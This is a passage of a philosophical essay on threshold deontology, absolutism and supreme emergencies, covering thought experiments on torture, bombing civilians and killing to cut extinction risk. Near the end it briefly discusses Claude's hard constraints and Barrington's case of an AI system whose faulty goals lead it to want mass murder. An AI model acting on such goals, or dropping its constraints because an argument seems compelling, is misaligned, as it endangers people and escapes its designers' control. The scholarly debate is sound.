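3. The number marks the difference between right and wrong.
4. The difference between right and wrong cannot be arbitrary.

Ellis thinks the choice of threshold is arbitrary because the two considerations have no common measure. Murder is supposed to be wrong in itself, whereas the case for committing it rests on the goal of reducing the number of deaths. He contrasts this with breaking the speed limit to get someone with a heart attack to hospital. People may disagree about how fast is too fast, but they know what sort of thing would resolve the disagreement, because the limit and the reason for breaking it both concern the protection of life and limb.

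Some people reply that a wise person can weigh the wrong against the harm without a formula. Ellis calls this "little more than bluff and rhetoric", because judgement must be based on something and nobody has said what. Others say that there is a correct number but we do not know it. Ellis compares this with the belief that a fetus becomes a person at some precise but unknown moment. He thinks that belief is false, but there might at least be some undiscovered fact about personhood that would explain such a moment. It is hard to imagine what further fact about saving 27 people could explain why the threshold falls there.

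Ellis also anticipates the reply that the threshold is vague, and grants that the change from wrong to right might be gradual, like the change from red to orange. But he argues that putting the transition roughly between 50 and 60 lives is no less arbitrary than putting it at exactly 57, since someone else could put it between 7 and 20. Agreement among nearly all observers settles roughly where red becomes orange, but it cannot settle where wrong becomes right, because a person must be able to ask whether everyone else is wrong about morality.

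Cook accepts that the two considerations have no common measure but still tries to locate the threshold. He replaces the single point with a range. In Ellis's series, for instance, the murder might be wrong before Act 50, permissible but not required from Act 50 to Act 100, and required after that. The range begins where people's intuitions become uncertain and ends where they become confident again. Cook would find these points by averaging a society's considered judgements, and he allows that different societies might have different thresholds. He thinks people's intuitions are the right evidence because the theory is meant to give structure to common-sense morality.

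The range is an improvement, since many people think Janik may kill the bystander without being sure that he must. The averaging is less convincing. Intuitions may well show what a society believes about killing, but if they also determine what is right, a frightened society that lowers its threshold cannot be making a mistake. Cook answers that people can revise their judgements after reflection and discussion. But they would still need a reason to revise them in one direction rather than the other, which is what Ellis was asking for.

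Moore's (2018) *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, published in Heidi Hurd's edited volume of essays on Alexander's work, addresses the suspicion that deontologists add thresholds only to escape embarrassing counterexamples. He argues that the constraint prevails below the threshold because it is more stringent than the obligation to prevent harm. Above the threshold, the obligation to prevent harm has become the more stringent one, so the same principle explains both results. If this is right, thresholds are a consequence of how obligations compete in ordinary cases and not an extra device. But Moore acknowledges that the principle requires an account of stringency that does not assume the answer. Without one, he has explained why there could be a threshold but not how to find it.

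Ellis's own solution is to treat morality like law. Legislators often have to choose a precise cutoff. They ask what the law is for, which gives them a rough range, and then choose a point within it. That choice is arbitrary but harmless. Ellis suggests that moral requirements are an extension of the law, with the same kind of purpose. This would solve the problem, but it would mean giving up the idea that killing is wrong in itself, which draws many people to deontology.

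### Odd results near the line

Alexander also argues that thresholds have strange consequences even if we know where they are. He supposes that the police may torture an innocent person only if at least 100 lives are at stake. A terrorist has hidden 100 hostages in different places, each with a bomb set to explode at noon. The police have caught his innocent mother and start torturing her because they believe this will make him give in. He tells them where one hostage is, which leaves only 99 people in danger, so the police have to stop. They have tortured a woman to save one person, which the threshold was supposed to rule out, and the other 99 hostages were needed only to reach the threshold.

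Cook replies that the police should continue because the torture is a single process, justified throughout by the fact that it will save all 100 hostages. He adds that if the terrorist stopped talking after revealing fifty locations, the torture would never have been permissible. The police could not have known this when they began, so on this account they cannot tell whether they are acting permissibly. The reply also implies that the police may continue torturing the mother to save the remaining 99, although a second police force that arrived at that moment would not be permitted to start.

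In another of Alexander's cases there are only 99 hostages. A man in a wheelchair is far enough from the bomb to survive, though he may be injured. The police trick him into moving closer, which raises the number of lives at stake to 100, and then torture the mother and save everyone. The man may even be better off, because he escapes the risk of injury. Cook says it was wrong to lure him there, since the police used one person as a means to make it permissible to use another. Cook also denies that volunteers could raise the total by walking into danger. This seems right, but it means that T cannot simply be a number of people in danger, because how they came to be there also matters.

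Both cases depend partly on what we count as one act. Huemer (2009), in *A Paradox for Weak Deontology*, shows that this is a problem for constraints in general. Two prisoners are being unjustly tortured with electric current. Mary cannot stop the torture, but she can turn two dials. One raises prisoner A's current slightly and lowers prisoner B's by twice as much, and the other does the reverse. Each adjustment harms one innocent person to give a greater but comparable benefit to another, which deontologists forbid. If Mary turns both dials, however, both prisoners suffer less. It is hard to believe that this is wrong, but it consists only of two acts that each seem wrong. Huemer concludes that consequentialism offers the most natural solution. His argument applies to absolutism too, so it gives no reason to prefer absolute constraints to constraints with thresholds.

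A more recent argument comes from *Moderate Deontology Requires Thinking...*, a post on the blog Bentham's Bulldog. Suppose a person should kill one innocent person to prevent more than 100 deaths, but not to prevent fewer. There are three rings of people, with 1 person in the first, 12 in the second and 144 in the third. The person in the first ring can either kill someone or pass the choice to the 12 people in the second ring. Each of them can then either kill someone or pass the choice to 12 people in the third ring, who will each kill someone.

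Each person in the second ring can kill one person or let 12 die. Twelve is well below the threshold, so they should all decline to kill, and 144 people will die. The person in the first ring therefore has to choose between killing one person and allowing 144 deaths. Because 144 is above the threshold, that person should kill.

Suppose that five of the people in the second ring would wrongly kill instead of passing. They would cause 5 deaths, and the seven who passed would allow 84 more. The total of 89 is below the threshold, so the person in the first ring should pass. Passing is right only if enough people would respond by acting wrongly. The post concludes that their wrongdoing counts in favour of passing, which seems absurd.

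One commenter on the post replied that what to do depends only on whether more than 100 people will die. This removes some of the absurdity, because the lower death toll counts in favour of passing, not the fact that some of the survivors owe their lives to a wrong. The person in the first ring would have the same reason to pass if five bombs had failed to go off. Another commenter pointed out that it can be bad to give moral people more choices of this kind, because the world becomes much worse when many of them do what is right. That is also true, but it describes a drawback of having constraints without removing it. An absolutist in the first ring would pass whatever happened, and 144 people would die.

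The example counts more against a fixed threshold than against a ratio. If the 12 people in the second ring decided together, they could kill 12 people and prevent 144 deaths, a net gain of 132 lives. A fixed threshold of 100 would require them to do this as a group, although it forbids each of them to do their part when deciding separately. Under a ratio of 100 to 1, killing 12 people would be justified only if it saved at least 1,200, so the killings are forbidden whether the 12 decide together or separately. Even with a ratio, what the person in the first ring should do depends on whether other people will act wrongly.

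### Whether the view is still deontology

Saul Smilansky, in *Can Deontologists Be Moderate?* (2003), argues that threshold deontology is misnamed. Suppose terrorists will destroy a major city unless we punish an innocent person. Smilansky allows that punishing the person may be the right decision, but he denies that anyone could make that decision as a deontologist, because punishing the innocent is a "paradigm of injustice". In his view, people who let constraints prevail in some cases and consequences in others are pluralists, who recognise more than one basic kind of moral consideration. He thinks calling them deontologists hides how divided ordinary morality is.

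A related worry is that the view is really consequentialism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a sliding threshold may give exactly the same verdicts as a consequentialism in which people give extra weight to what they do themselves. With a ratio of 50 to 1, for example, a person could count each killing they commit as fifty times as bad as a death they fail to prevent.

Cook replies to Smilansky that constraints have priority in threshold deontology. Thresholds are so high that constraints nearly always prevail, and threshold deontologists have to decide how serious a constraint is before they can ask what would override it. Cook concedes that a view with low thresholds might really be pluralism. But this makes the difference between threshold deontology and pluralism a matter of degree. Smilansky's objection is about what kind of theory threshold deontology is, and a theory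 that gives one consideration fifty times the weight of another still has two considerations.

Johnson's better answer is that the constraint continues to apply even when someone may infringe it. She compares Janik, who in this version of the case kills the bystander to save 10,001 people, with Claudia, a rich woman who achieves the same net gain by giving a million dollars to a charity that saves 10,000. We admire Claudia if she is proud and excited, but if Janik is excited, we think something is wrong with him. We expect him to hesitate, to mourn, and to find some way of honouring the person he killed. Johnson calls what he should feel "tragic remorse", a term she borrows from Stephen de Wijze. It includes guilt and shame, but not the belief that he should have acted differently.

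This resembles Walzer's account of dirty hands, but Walzer thinks that the leader has committed a crime, while Johnson thinks that Janik has compromised someone's dignity without doing anything wrong. Johnson uses this to answer Alexander's charge that the theory treats victims as "expendable resources" once the harm passes the threshold, since nobody owes remorse to a resource. A consequentialist could agree that Janik should feel terrible, because people who kill without remorse are dangerous. But Johnson thinks the remorse is appropriate because of what Janik did to the bystander, whether or not it has good effects.

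She also argues that thresholds come from respect for persons. Respecting people's dignity means not using them in certain ways, but also taking account of those who will die if we do nothing. If so, concern for the millions is part of deontology rather than borrowed from consequentialism. This would also weaken Ellis's claim that the two sides have nothing in common, because both would express the same value. It would not determine how many deaths outweigh one killing.

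### How high the threshold is

Anyone who thinks that Leona must not kill her patient and that Janik may kill the bystander has to accept a threshold somewhere between five lives and several million. The arguments for threshold deontology do little to narrow this range. Nagel's threshold of fifty would permit a murder to save the 400 people on Ellis's aeroplane, while a threshold of a thousand would forbid it. Moore sets the threshold for torturing an innocent person so high that almost none of the decisions real interrogators face, and perhaps none, would reach it. These thresholds are also for deaths that are certain unless someone acts, so they do not by themselves settle what people may do about deaths that are only possible.

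## The case against any exception

Threshold deontologists disagree about how many lives would justify killing an innocent person, but absolutists think that no number would. Others believe that killing civilians in a supreme emergency is wrong but that the people who do it may deserve to be excused. Some consequentialists see nothing wrong in principle with killing one person to save a million but still recommend a rule without exceptions, because people so often misjudge when such a killing is necessary.

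### Anscombe on murder

The Oxford philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe unsuccessfully opposed the university's decision to give Harry Truman an honorary degree. In *Mr. Truman's Degree* (1956), she argued that everyone knew Truman for the atomic bombings and that the bombings were murder.

Anscombe's principle is that choosing to kill the innocent as a means to one's ends is always murder. By "innocent" she meant "not harming" rather than "blameless". So an army may attack conscripts who never wanted to fight, even while they sleep, but it may not harm them once they surrender. A farmer whose wheat might feed the troops is innocent, but people who supply the means of fighting are not.

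Anscombe's principle forbids killing innocent people as a means to an end. Like the traditional rules of war, it allows a careful attack on a military target even if the attack is certain to kill some innocent people. The attack becomes murder if the attackers are unscrupulous about the risk, or if they can hit their target only by attacking something that includes large numbers of innocent people. Anscombe printed a letter from a Dutch correspondent who said that British bombers had breached the dykes of Zeeland and drowned hundreds of civilians. She added that the purpose was to trap some fleeing German soldiers, and she thought the correspondent had a point.

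Anscombe's opponents asked whether she would refuse to boil one baby to save a thousand people from a frightful disaster, or a million if a thousand was not enough. She agreed that the atomic bombs had probably saved a huge number of lives, given the conditions at the time, but she blamed those conditions on the Allies' demand for unconditional surrender, as Walzer would two decades later. This reply addresses Hiroshima but does not answer the question about the baby. Walzer needed the reply because he would allow a government to kill civilians in a genuine emergency. On Anscombe's principle, the bombing would have been murder even if an invasion had been unavoidable, so her objection did not depend on it.

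Her best argument for the principle is that the state's reason for killing anybody does not extend to people who are harming nobody. Law without force is ineffectual, and people without law are miserable, so the state may use deadly force against rioters, violent criminals and invaders, whose actions somebody has to stop. Anscombe calls the lives of the innocent "the actual point of society". On this account, a government's duty to protect its citizens comes with a limited power, as a bodyguard's does, so Walzer cannot infer from the duty alone that leaders may kill whomever they must. But a threshold deontologist could accept this account of ordinary authority and say that a catastrophe gives leaders a reason to go beyond it.

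Anscombe objected to weighing murder against other considerations at all. She complained that Oxford's moral philosophers thought the duty to secure some advantage might outweigh the duty not to kill the innocent, and that they had given up the idea of excluding any class of actions absolutely. Stuchlik, who writes about her account of murder, says she took Oxford's award of an honorary degree to Truman as evidence that the university's members could not affirm that murder is always to be condemned. Someone who excludes an act absolutely, rather than giving great weight to the duty against it, doesn't weigh it against its benefits and so has no use for a threshold.

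Her reasons for excluding it were partly religious. *(Anscombe on) Absolute Prohibitions* (2019) quotes a list of forbidden acts from her essay "Modern Moral Philosophy" that includes treachery, adultery, idolatry and killing the innocent "for any purpose, however good". In a 1961 essay, excerpted in Patheos' *Anscombe on War and Double Effect*, she appeals to the teaching that divine law forbids shedding innocent blood. People who believe that God forbids murder can leave the consequences to God, but those who don't will want another reason to accept that the number of lives never matters.

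### Whether a right can be overridden

In *Morality and mortality*, Schwartz and Comer (2018) base their case on rights, though they too draw on religious ethics. They distinguish rights that people acquire through circumstances, and that can change with those circumstances, from rights that people have because they are persons. They argue that an innocent person's right to life is of the second kind, so an emergency cannot remove it. In their view, Walzer treats it as if it were acquired. They contend that the leaders of the Church of England would have rejected his argument had they heard it in 1940.

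The historical claim is hard to test, and the Church's leaders disagreed about the bombing later in the war. George Bell, the Bishop of Chichester, condemned it in the House of Lords in 1944, while Cyril Garbett, the Archbishop of York, defended it as the lesser evil.

The philosophical claim does not rule out Walzer's exception. Walzer agrees that the victims keep their rights even when leaders override them. Similarly, a hiker who breaks into a stranger's cabin to survive a blizzard owes the owner for the damage because the owner's right still exists. To rule out the exception, Schwartz and Comer need to show that the right to life is inviolable as well as permanent, which is the point in dispute. There is some reason to think it is inviolable, since a right that gives way to sufficiently important purposes fails its owner when powerful people have the strongest reasons to kill them.

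International law supports the absolutist position. Brian Orend points out in *Is There a Supreme Emergency Exemption?* (2005) that it nowhere accepts military necessity as a valid reason for setting aside the rules of war. The drafters had already allowed for necessity when they wrote the rules.

### What an absolute rule leaves open

Bellamy (2004), in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*, rejects the criticism that absolutism asks leaders to stand by while an enemy destroys their people, arguing that they would still have a great deal of freedom. A government facing disaster can stop asking its soldiers to run extra risks to spare enemy civilians. Pilots can fly higher to avoid anti-aircraft fire, and commanders can send more aircraft with more bombs to make up for the lost accuracy. Bellamy thinks the ban on targeting civilians might even allow small nuclear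 weapons against concentrations of troops. These measures would kill more civilians than an ordinary campaign would, but without targeting them.

Bellamy also argues that governments help create the choice between murder and destruction. The leaders of Britain's air force had favoured attacks on industrial and civilian centres since the First World War. One officer, John Slessor, wanted to use aircraft against enemy supply lines and in support of ground troops, but his ideas had less influence, so ministers had fewer options in 1940 than they might have had. An absolute rule has an advantage over a high threshold here, because armed forces that rule out killing civilians from the start have to develop other plans, while those that expect an exception may prepare to use it.

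This defence makes the rule easier for governments to follow, but also less protective. Bellamy admits he cannot prove that fewer civilians would die, but he thinks it likely because his rule would prevent some of the most reckless bombing and the revenge attacks that follow it. Anscombe's version would forbid some of what he allows, since a crew that scatters bombs from a great height over a crowded town is either unscrupulous about the risk or attacking the town. Absolutists must therefore choose between a lenient rule, which lets a desperate government do nearly as much harm by naming a military target, and a strict one, which might leave it defenceless. They must also decide how large a risk of killing an innocent person counts as breaking the rule.

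In some cases even a lenient rule forbids every way of preventing the catastrophe. An absolutist must tell Johnson's Janik to let millions die, and would have to say the same if the nuclear devices were going to kill everyone on Earth.

Some people can accept such answers because they trust that justice will win eventually. Orend discusses Andrew Fiala's suggestion that Kant could insist on the rules of war because he believed history would end in the victory of liberal democracy, which would make any one defeat temporary. Orend doubts that this was Kant's reason, since Kant also held that doing right might not improve the world. Whatever Kant's reason, such trust cannot help people accept extinction. A people that accepts destruction rather than commit murder may hope that others will follow its example, but extinction would leave no others. Absolutism remains consistent even then, because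 it limits what people may do without guaranteeing a good result. But few people can believe that one killing would be worse than the end of humanity, or that killing one person to prevent that end would be wrong.

### Wrong but excused

Orend thinks no real government would obey an absolute rule in a supreme emergency, but he also rejects Walzer's claim that a leader can have a duty to do wrong. He calls such an emergency a moral tragedy, in which every option involves a serious wrong. The government either commits murder by killing enemy civilians or fails to protect its own people from murder.

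To explain the excuse, he imagines that A is trying to kill B, and B grabs C, an innocent bystander, as a shield. B has no right to do this, because C has done nothing to lose her rights. But if B acted out of mortal terror, we might decide not to blame or punish him.

Orend thinks a country in a supreme emergency is in B's position and will do whatever it can to survive. He therefore gives it rules of prudence rather than permission. It should take extreme measures only as a last resort, announce its intentions beforehand, and appeal to other countries for help. Its aim must be survival, not revenge, and the measures must have a reasonable chance of success. He doubts that killing civilians would help much, since the threat comes from the enemy's army.

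In principle, an excuse differs from a permission in three ways. A general can ask in advance for permission to bomb a city in a supreme emergency, and Walzer would say yes while Orend would say no. An excuse also depends on the condition of the person who acts, so B's terror would not excuse a calm friend who helped him drag C into danger. Finally, C may fight back, because B is wronging her even if nobody should punish him. It is less clear that people may resist a fully justified act.

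Orend's proposals remove much of the difference. He wants the country to give a full public account of what it did, but he opposes any trials or shaming and extends the excuse to everyone involved. He thinks singling out Harris was unfair because Churchill and others also took part in the bombing. Orend therefore wants nobody to suffer for early bombing that he considers wrong, while Walzer wants the country to mark it as a crime despite thinking it was right. A leader who cared mainly about the aftermath might prefer Orend's view, even though it condemns the bombing.

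Colaner, in *How Just War Theory May Survive Without the Supreme Emergency Exemption*, argues that Orend does little more than rename Walzer's paradox a dilemma. He also thinks both views help people who deny that war has any rules. General Sherman defended his conduct in the American Civil War by saying that war is hell. Colaner says Sherman's point was that if every option is morally wrong, the only question left is which one will work.

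Anscombe had noticed that pacifism has a similar effect. People who believe that all war is evil, but that their country has to fight, conclude that they may as well fight without limits. She compared them to a swindler who says he respects absolute honesty, but that it would require him to own no property, and so goes on swindling. Orend can answer that some wrongs are worse than others, so a leader whose options are all wrong should still choose the least bad one. But that answer requires moral guidance about which wrong is worse, and his rules are only prudential.

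Primoratz objects that the excuse does not apply to the people who make these decisions. Terror might excuse a soldier who panics on the battlefield, but government committees compare the alternatives before deciding whether to bomb cities. If a minister panicked, the others would ask him to leave. Churchill and his colleagues left extensive records of their deliberations, which do not show them acting on instinct.

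A defender of the excuse could drop the appeal to terror and rely on the tragedy alone, since it seems unfair to blame people who had no permissible option. But this works only if a government also does wrong by refusing to commit murder. Anscombe's account of the state's authority implies that it does not, because protecting citizens by murder is not part of the state's job. On her view, refusing is always permissible, so the situation, however terrible, is not a tragedy in Orend's sense.

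### A rule for people who misjudge

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, defends strict rules on consequentialist grounds. He thinks humans should obey the prohibition on murder because they cannot trust their own judgement about when to break it, though he does not think the prohibition is ultimate.

His explanation is evolutionary. Some of our ancestors believed they were morally better than the corrupt people in power, replaced them, and then exploited power in the same way. This helped them reproduce, so their descendants inherited the tendency. People can therefore sincerely say they want power for the good of the group, although other evolved dispositions will lead them to use it for themselves. Yudkowsky describes such people as running on "corrupted hardware". Since they would tend to believe that their having power would benefit the group whether or not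 it was true, their belief is weak evidence that it would.

Yudkowsky's remedy is a rule that people who care about their group should not seize power by cheating, even when the group would benefit. The rule sounds contradictory, but he words it this way because a rule against seizing power when it only *seems* beneficial would be easy to evade. A would-be ruler could reply that in this case it really is beneficial. He proposes the same form of rule for murder.

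Suppose, for illustration, that people are tempted to break a constraint on 100,000 occasions, and that doing so would prevent a disaster on 100 of them. They feel sure that it would on 90 of those 100 occasions, but also on 5% of the other 99,900, so they are right 90 times and wrong 4,995 times. Someone who feels sure is therefore right less than 2% of the time.

The same numbers also show the limits of this argument. If each of the 90 correct decisions saves a million people, acting whenever one feels sure will save more lives than it takes, unless the acts kill an average of more than about 17,700 people each. A single murder kills far fewer than that, though a campaign against cities could kill far more. The possibility of error therefore supports a very high threshold, but a consequentialist has to admit that a large enough disaster could meet it.

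Yudkowsky considers telling philosophers that no human can be as certain as their thought experiments require, but he calls this a dodge because people can be forced to make such choices in real life. He notes that every legal system accepts that catching the guilty means imprisoning some innocent people.

A better argument for having no exception is that the person deciding whether a case meets the threshold has the same faulty judgement. Someone who can wrongly believe that a thousand lives depend on a murder may also wrongly believe that a million do. Primoratz reports that Nathanson defends an absolute rule partly because people tend to see any urgent threat as a supreme emergency. Many Americans would have used the phrase after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and Osama bin Laden's supporters probably saw the United States as an equally grave threat to them.

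Primoratz replies that people can misapply any moral rule, and that the argument weakens as the harm from keeping the rule grows. He imagines a people who face extermination and can prevent it only by attacking civilians. It would be strange, he argues, to tell them to accept their fate because others might later break the rule without good reason. But he assumes that these people are right about the threat, and Nathanson worries about people who are wrong but feel just as sure. Requiring people to convince someone less frightened before they act would address that worry without dooming the people in Primoratz's example, provided they had time.

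Yudkowsky's mechanism also covers fewer cases than his rule. It explains why people overestimate the benefits of acts that would give them power or profit, but the surgeon who considers killing the patient with the antibody would gain neither and might go to prison. The essay presents no experimental evidence for its evolutionary explanation, although many revolutionaries have behaved as it predicts.

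In *The Precipice* (2020), his book on existential risk, Toby Ord warns on more practical grounds that people feel licensed to do whatever it takes when the stakes are immense and others are slow to act. He says they must never give in to this temptation. One person who acts without integrity, he argues, could discredit the whole cause. The warning applies even to people who have judged the danger correctly, but it matters most when others are likely to find out what they did.

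The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 illustrated both warnings. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had funded work on existential risk as part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its members' money and time. A jury later convicted him of fraud. Within days of the collapse, members of the movement linked to Yudkowsky's essay in posts about FTX, one of which said that fraud in the service of effective altruism was unacceptable.

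Yudkowsky did not think a well-designed AI would need the same rule. He regarded corruption by power as a human adaptation that would not appear in such a system by itself, so he thought it might be right for the AI to push one person in front of a train to save five. Anthropic has nevertheless given its model Claude some absolute rules. *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, relies mainly on Claude's judgement but adds a few "hard constraints", such as never helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties. Claude is supposed to keep to these even when an argument for breaking them seems compelling. Anthropic said in its announcement that firm rules can make a model more predictable, transparent and testable, but conceded that they can work badly in situations nobody anticipated. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical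 Framework* quotes the company's main reason for putting such limits ahead of Claude's own ethics, which is that it worries its efforts to give Claude good values will fail. If they did, those bad values might lead Claude to find a bad argument convincing, and its confidence would be as weak a guide as that of Yudkowsky's revolutionaries.

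## How probable the catastrophe must be

People facing real dangers seldom have Janik's certainty, and they can be uncertain about three different things.

The surgeon whose patient carries the rare antibody is a convenient example. The infection might die out by itself, the antibody might not work, and the patient might survive the extraction. Each doubt has its own probability:

- The probability of catastrophe is the chance that a million people will die if the surgeon does nothing.
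- The probability of success is the chance that the antibody will save them if they would otherwise have died.
- The probability of a violation is the chance that the extraction will break a constraint, in this case by killing an innocent person.

Suppose these are 50%, 20% and 30%. The extraction then lowers the risk of disaster from 50% to 40%, which saves 100,000 people on average, and it has a 30% chance of killing the patient.

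Whether a likely catastrophe justifies a drastic act depends on how much the act would lower its probability. If a catastrophe is 50% likely and an act has a 1 in 500 chance of preventing it, the act lowers the risk by only 0.1 percentage points.

### Walzer's refusal to use numbers

In Walzer's wager, the probability of a violation is 100%, but the other two probabilities are uncertain. Walzer gives no figures for them because he doesn't know what they were or how anyone could calculate them, even with hindsight. He also doubts that different figures would affect the moral argument unless they were very different.

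This is reasonable for Britain in 1940. A German victory was plainly a serious possibility, and the argument hardly changes if its probability was 40% or 70%. But this gives no guidance about a danger whose probability might be one in ten or one in a million.

Walzer's view is that the more certain a German victory was, the more justified the bombing was. This holds only if bombing's chance of preventing that victory stays the same. Suppose bombing had a 20% chance of preventing a German victory that would otherwise have happened. It would then have lowered the risk by 10 percentage points if that victory was 50% likely, and by 18 points if it was 90% likely. But defeat can also be nearly certain because nothing the defenders do will make much difference. If bombing would only have lowered the probability of a German victory from 99% to 98%, Britain would have been in greater danger than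 in the first two cases but would have had a weaker case for killing civilians.

### One chance in eight million

Threshold deontologists usually state the threshold as a number of lives, so they need a way to apply it when nobody knows whether those lives will be lost. The obvious way is to use the expected loss, which is the number of people a disaster would kill multiplied by its probability. On this reading, someone may break a constraint if doing so reduces the expected loss by more than the threshold.

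In the Fake Nous blog post *Here, I refute lexical priority theories in ethics*, Huemer argues that moderate deontologists, who would violate rights for large enough benefits, should also be willing to risk violating them for large enough expected benefits.

The results are alarming when the possible disaster is human extinction. Suppose the threshold for killing an innocent person is 1,000 lives, and extinction would kill 8 billion people. A killing then passes the threshold if it lowers the risk of extinction by just over 1 in 8 million. A higher threshold raises the required reduction, but counting future generations lowers it.

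| Threshold for killing one person | Reduction in risk needed if 8 billion lives are at stake | Reduction needed if a trillion present and future lives are at stake |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 lives | 1 in 8 million | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1 million lives | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 100 million lives | 1 in 80 | 1 in 10,000 |

Constraints would almost never bind anyone who believed extinction was possible and that they could do something about it. Someone who thought robbing a bank to pay for asteroid research would lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 5 million would be allowed to shoot the guard, and someone who thought the research would raise the risk by the same amount would be allowed to shoot the astronomers. Nobody can measure changes this small, so neither could show that the other was wrong.

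But the reading is hard to dismiss. Suppose killing one person would certainly save 1,000 people chosen at random from the 8 billion alive. This would lower each person's risk of death by 1 in 8 million. A killing that lowered the risk of extinction by 1 in 8 million would reduce each person's risk by the same amount. People who cared only about their own survival would have no reason to prefer one killing to the other.

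If eight million people were killed in separate emergencies, each to lower the risk of a disaster by 1 in 8 million, only about one of those deaths would prevent one. A consequentialist could accept this, because eight million deaths are far fewer than eight billion. A threshold deontologist has a reason to refuse, since nearly all the victims would have died without saving anybody, whereas in the cases that make thresholds attractive, such as Janik's, the killing does save people.

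### Floors and weak evidence

One way to avoid this result is to set a probability floor, a minimum probability of catastrophe below which no one may break a constraint. A floor of 10% would rule out killing to prevent a one-in-a-million disaster. But if the disaster were 20% likely, the floor would still allow killing to lower the risk by 1 in 8 million. The floor therefore has to apply to the reduction in risk as well.

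Suppose that a killing can be permissible only if it lowers the risk of a catastrophe by at least one percentage point. A killing that lowered the risk of extinction by 1.01 points could then be permissible, while one that lowered it by 0.99 points would be wrong, although it would save 79 million people on average. Yet the threshold of 1,000 lives would permit a killing that was certain to save 1,001.

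The floor also makes an act's permissibility depend on how people group their options. If two killings would each lower the risk by 0.6 points, both are wrong separately but might be permissible as a single plan. A floor on the probability of the danger itself has the same problem. A world facing a hundred independent dangers, each with a probability of 0.9%, has about a 60% chance of suffering at least one, but a 1% floor would rule out extreme measures against any of them.

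A gradual discount, such as squaring the reduction in risk before multiplying it by the number of lives, would remove the jump. To meet a threshold of 1,000 lives, a killing would then have to lower the risk of extinction by about 1 in 2,800 instead of 1 in 8 million. But there is no obvious reason to square the reduction rather than cube it, and the result still depends on whether reductions are counted together or separately. A reduction of one percentage point would count as 800,000 lives, while two half-point reductions counted separately would total only 400,000.

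Another possible repair is to require a justified belief. This would exclude the bank robber, who has no good evidence about the effects of the robbery, but not an astronomer who had carefully calculated that some act would lower the risk of an asteroid strike by 1 in 5 million, because a belief about a tiny probability can be as well justified as any other. The astronomer would be excluded only if the requirement were a justified belief that the act *will* work. That would amount to a very high minimum probability of success, with the same consequence that Primoratz accepts: a threatened people may have to perish because nobody could be confident of a remedy.

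A third repair is to discount estimates that rest on weak evidence. Suppose someone estimates that a killing would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point, but people who make such estimates are right only once in a thousand times, and when they are wrong the killing achieves nothing. The discounted reduction is 1 in 100,000, which still saves 80,000 people on average. For the average number saved to fall below 1,000, these estimates would have to be right less than once in 80,000 times.

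So large a discount may sometimes be appropriate. In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) considers an AI system that wants to kill millions of innocent people. The system might have correctly worked out that this would be for the best, but it is much more likely to have goals its designers did not intend. Suppose, for illustration, that one system in a thousand has faulty goals that make it want to commit mass murder, and that one in a billion correctly concludes that mass murder is necessary. A system that wants to commit mass murder is then about a million times more likely to be faulty than correct. In arguing for strict rules, Yudkowsky treats people's own conclusions that they ought to kill in a similar way. But someone who discounts such conclusions this heavily will also do nothing in a genuine emergency unless the evidence is overwhelming.

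### When the act could make the danger worse

These calculations assume that a killing either helps or does nothing, but it could also increase the danger. Suppose an act has a 1% chance of lowering the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points and a 2% chance of raising it by the same amount. The possible benefit alone is an average reduction of 0.001 percentage points, which would save 80,000 lives, or 80 times the threshold. But the possible harm averages 160,000 lives lost, so on balance the act would cause an average of 80,000 deaths in addition to the victim's, and even a consequentialist should reject it.

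If the two percentages were the other way round, the act would pass the threshold easily. The verdict depends on which of two small numbers is larger, and the person deciding may have no idea which it is. *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discusses a broader difficulty called the problem of cluelessness. Even mundane choices have many long-term, indirect effects, which makes it hard to apply expected value to real decisions.

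If the chances of helping and harming seem equal, the expected benefit is zero and the killing has nothing in its favour. This answers many claims about tiny reductions in risk without a floor, but not all of them, because people sometimes have good reason to think an act is slightly more likely to help than to harm. That slight advantage is enough if the threshold counts expected lives.

### When the violation is uncertain

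Most philosophical work on constraints and risk concerns the probability of a violation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, deontologists have only recently begun to ask how to judge an act that might break a constraint. Jackson and Smith (2006) argue in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* that absolutists cannot give an acceptable answer. In their main example, a skier is about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier, and nobody knows whether the skier is endangering them on purpose.

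Jackson and Smith assume that an absolutist would forbid the shooting if the skier meant no harm. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, points out that many absolutists would disagree, so he develops the argument using Anscombe's rule against knowingly punishing an innocent person. He considers three views on how much risk an absolutist may take.

The strictest absolutist view is that no risk of violating a prohibition is acceptable, however small. Courts could then never punish anybody, since any defendant might be innocent. An absolute duty to keep promises would be even more restrictive, because almost anything a person does might break a promise they have forgotten. At the other extreme, an absolutist could say that the prohibition applies only when a violation is certain, but then it would almost never apply, because almost nothing is certain.

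The remaining answer is to set a limit. Suppose nobody may take more than a 1% risk of killing an innocent person, whatever the benefits, but smaller risks are permissible if enough lives depend on them. Now suppose there are two skiers on different mountains, and shooting either one has a 0.6% chance of killing an innocent person. A guard may shoot either one alone. But a guard who shoots both has about a 1.2% chance of killing at least one innocent person (1 − 0.994²), which is above the limit.

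Huemer thinks this conflicts with a principle he calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If it is right to do A whether or not one does B, and right to do B whether or not one does A, then it is right to do both. The principle doesn't apply when doing one act would make the other wrong. For example, if cutting either the red wire or the blue one would defuse a bomb, but cutting both would set it off, it is not right to cut the red wire after cutting the blue one. The two shootings don't affect each other in this way.

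An absolutist could apply the limit to the total risk from everything a person does, so that shooting the first skier uses up most of the risk that person may take. Huemer replies that this would make criminal justice impossible. If each conviction has only a 0.001% chance of punishing an innocent person, a court system will pass a 1% limit after about 1,000 convictions. Counting each juror's decisions separately would not help much either. Under a 5% limit, a jury of first-time jurors might convict someone who was 95% likely to be guilty, while a jury that had already taken a 4% risk in another trial would need 99%.

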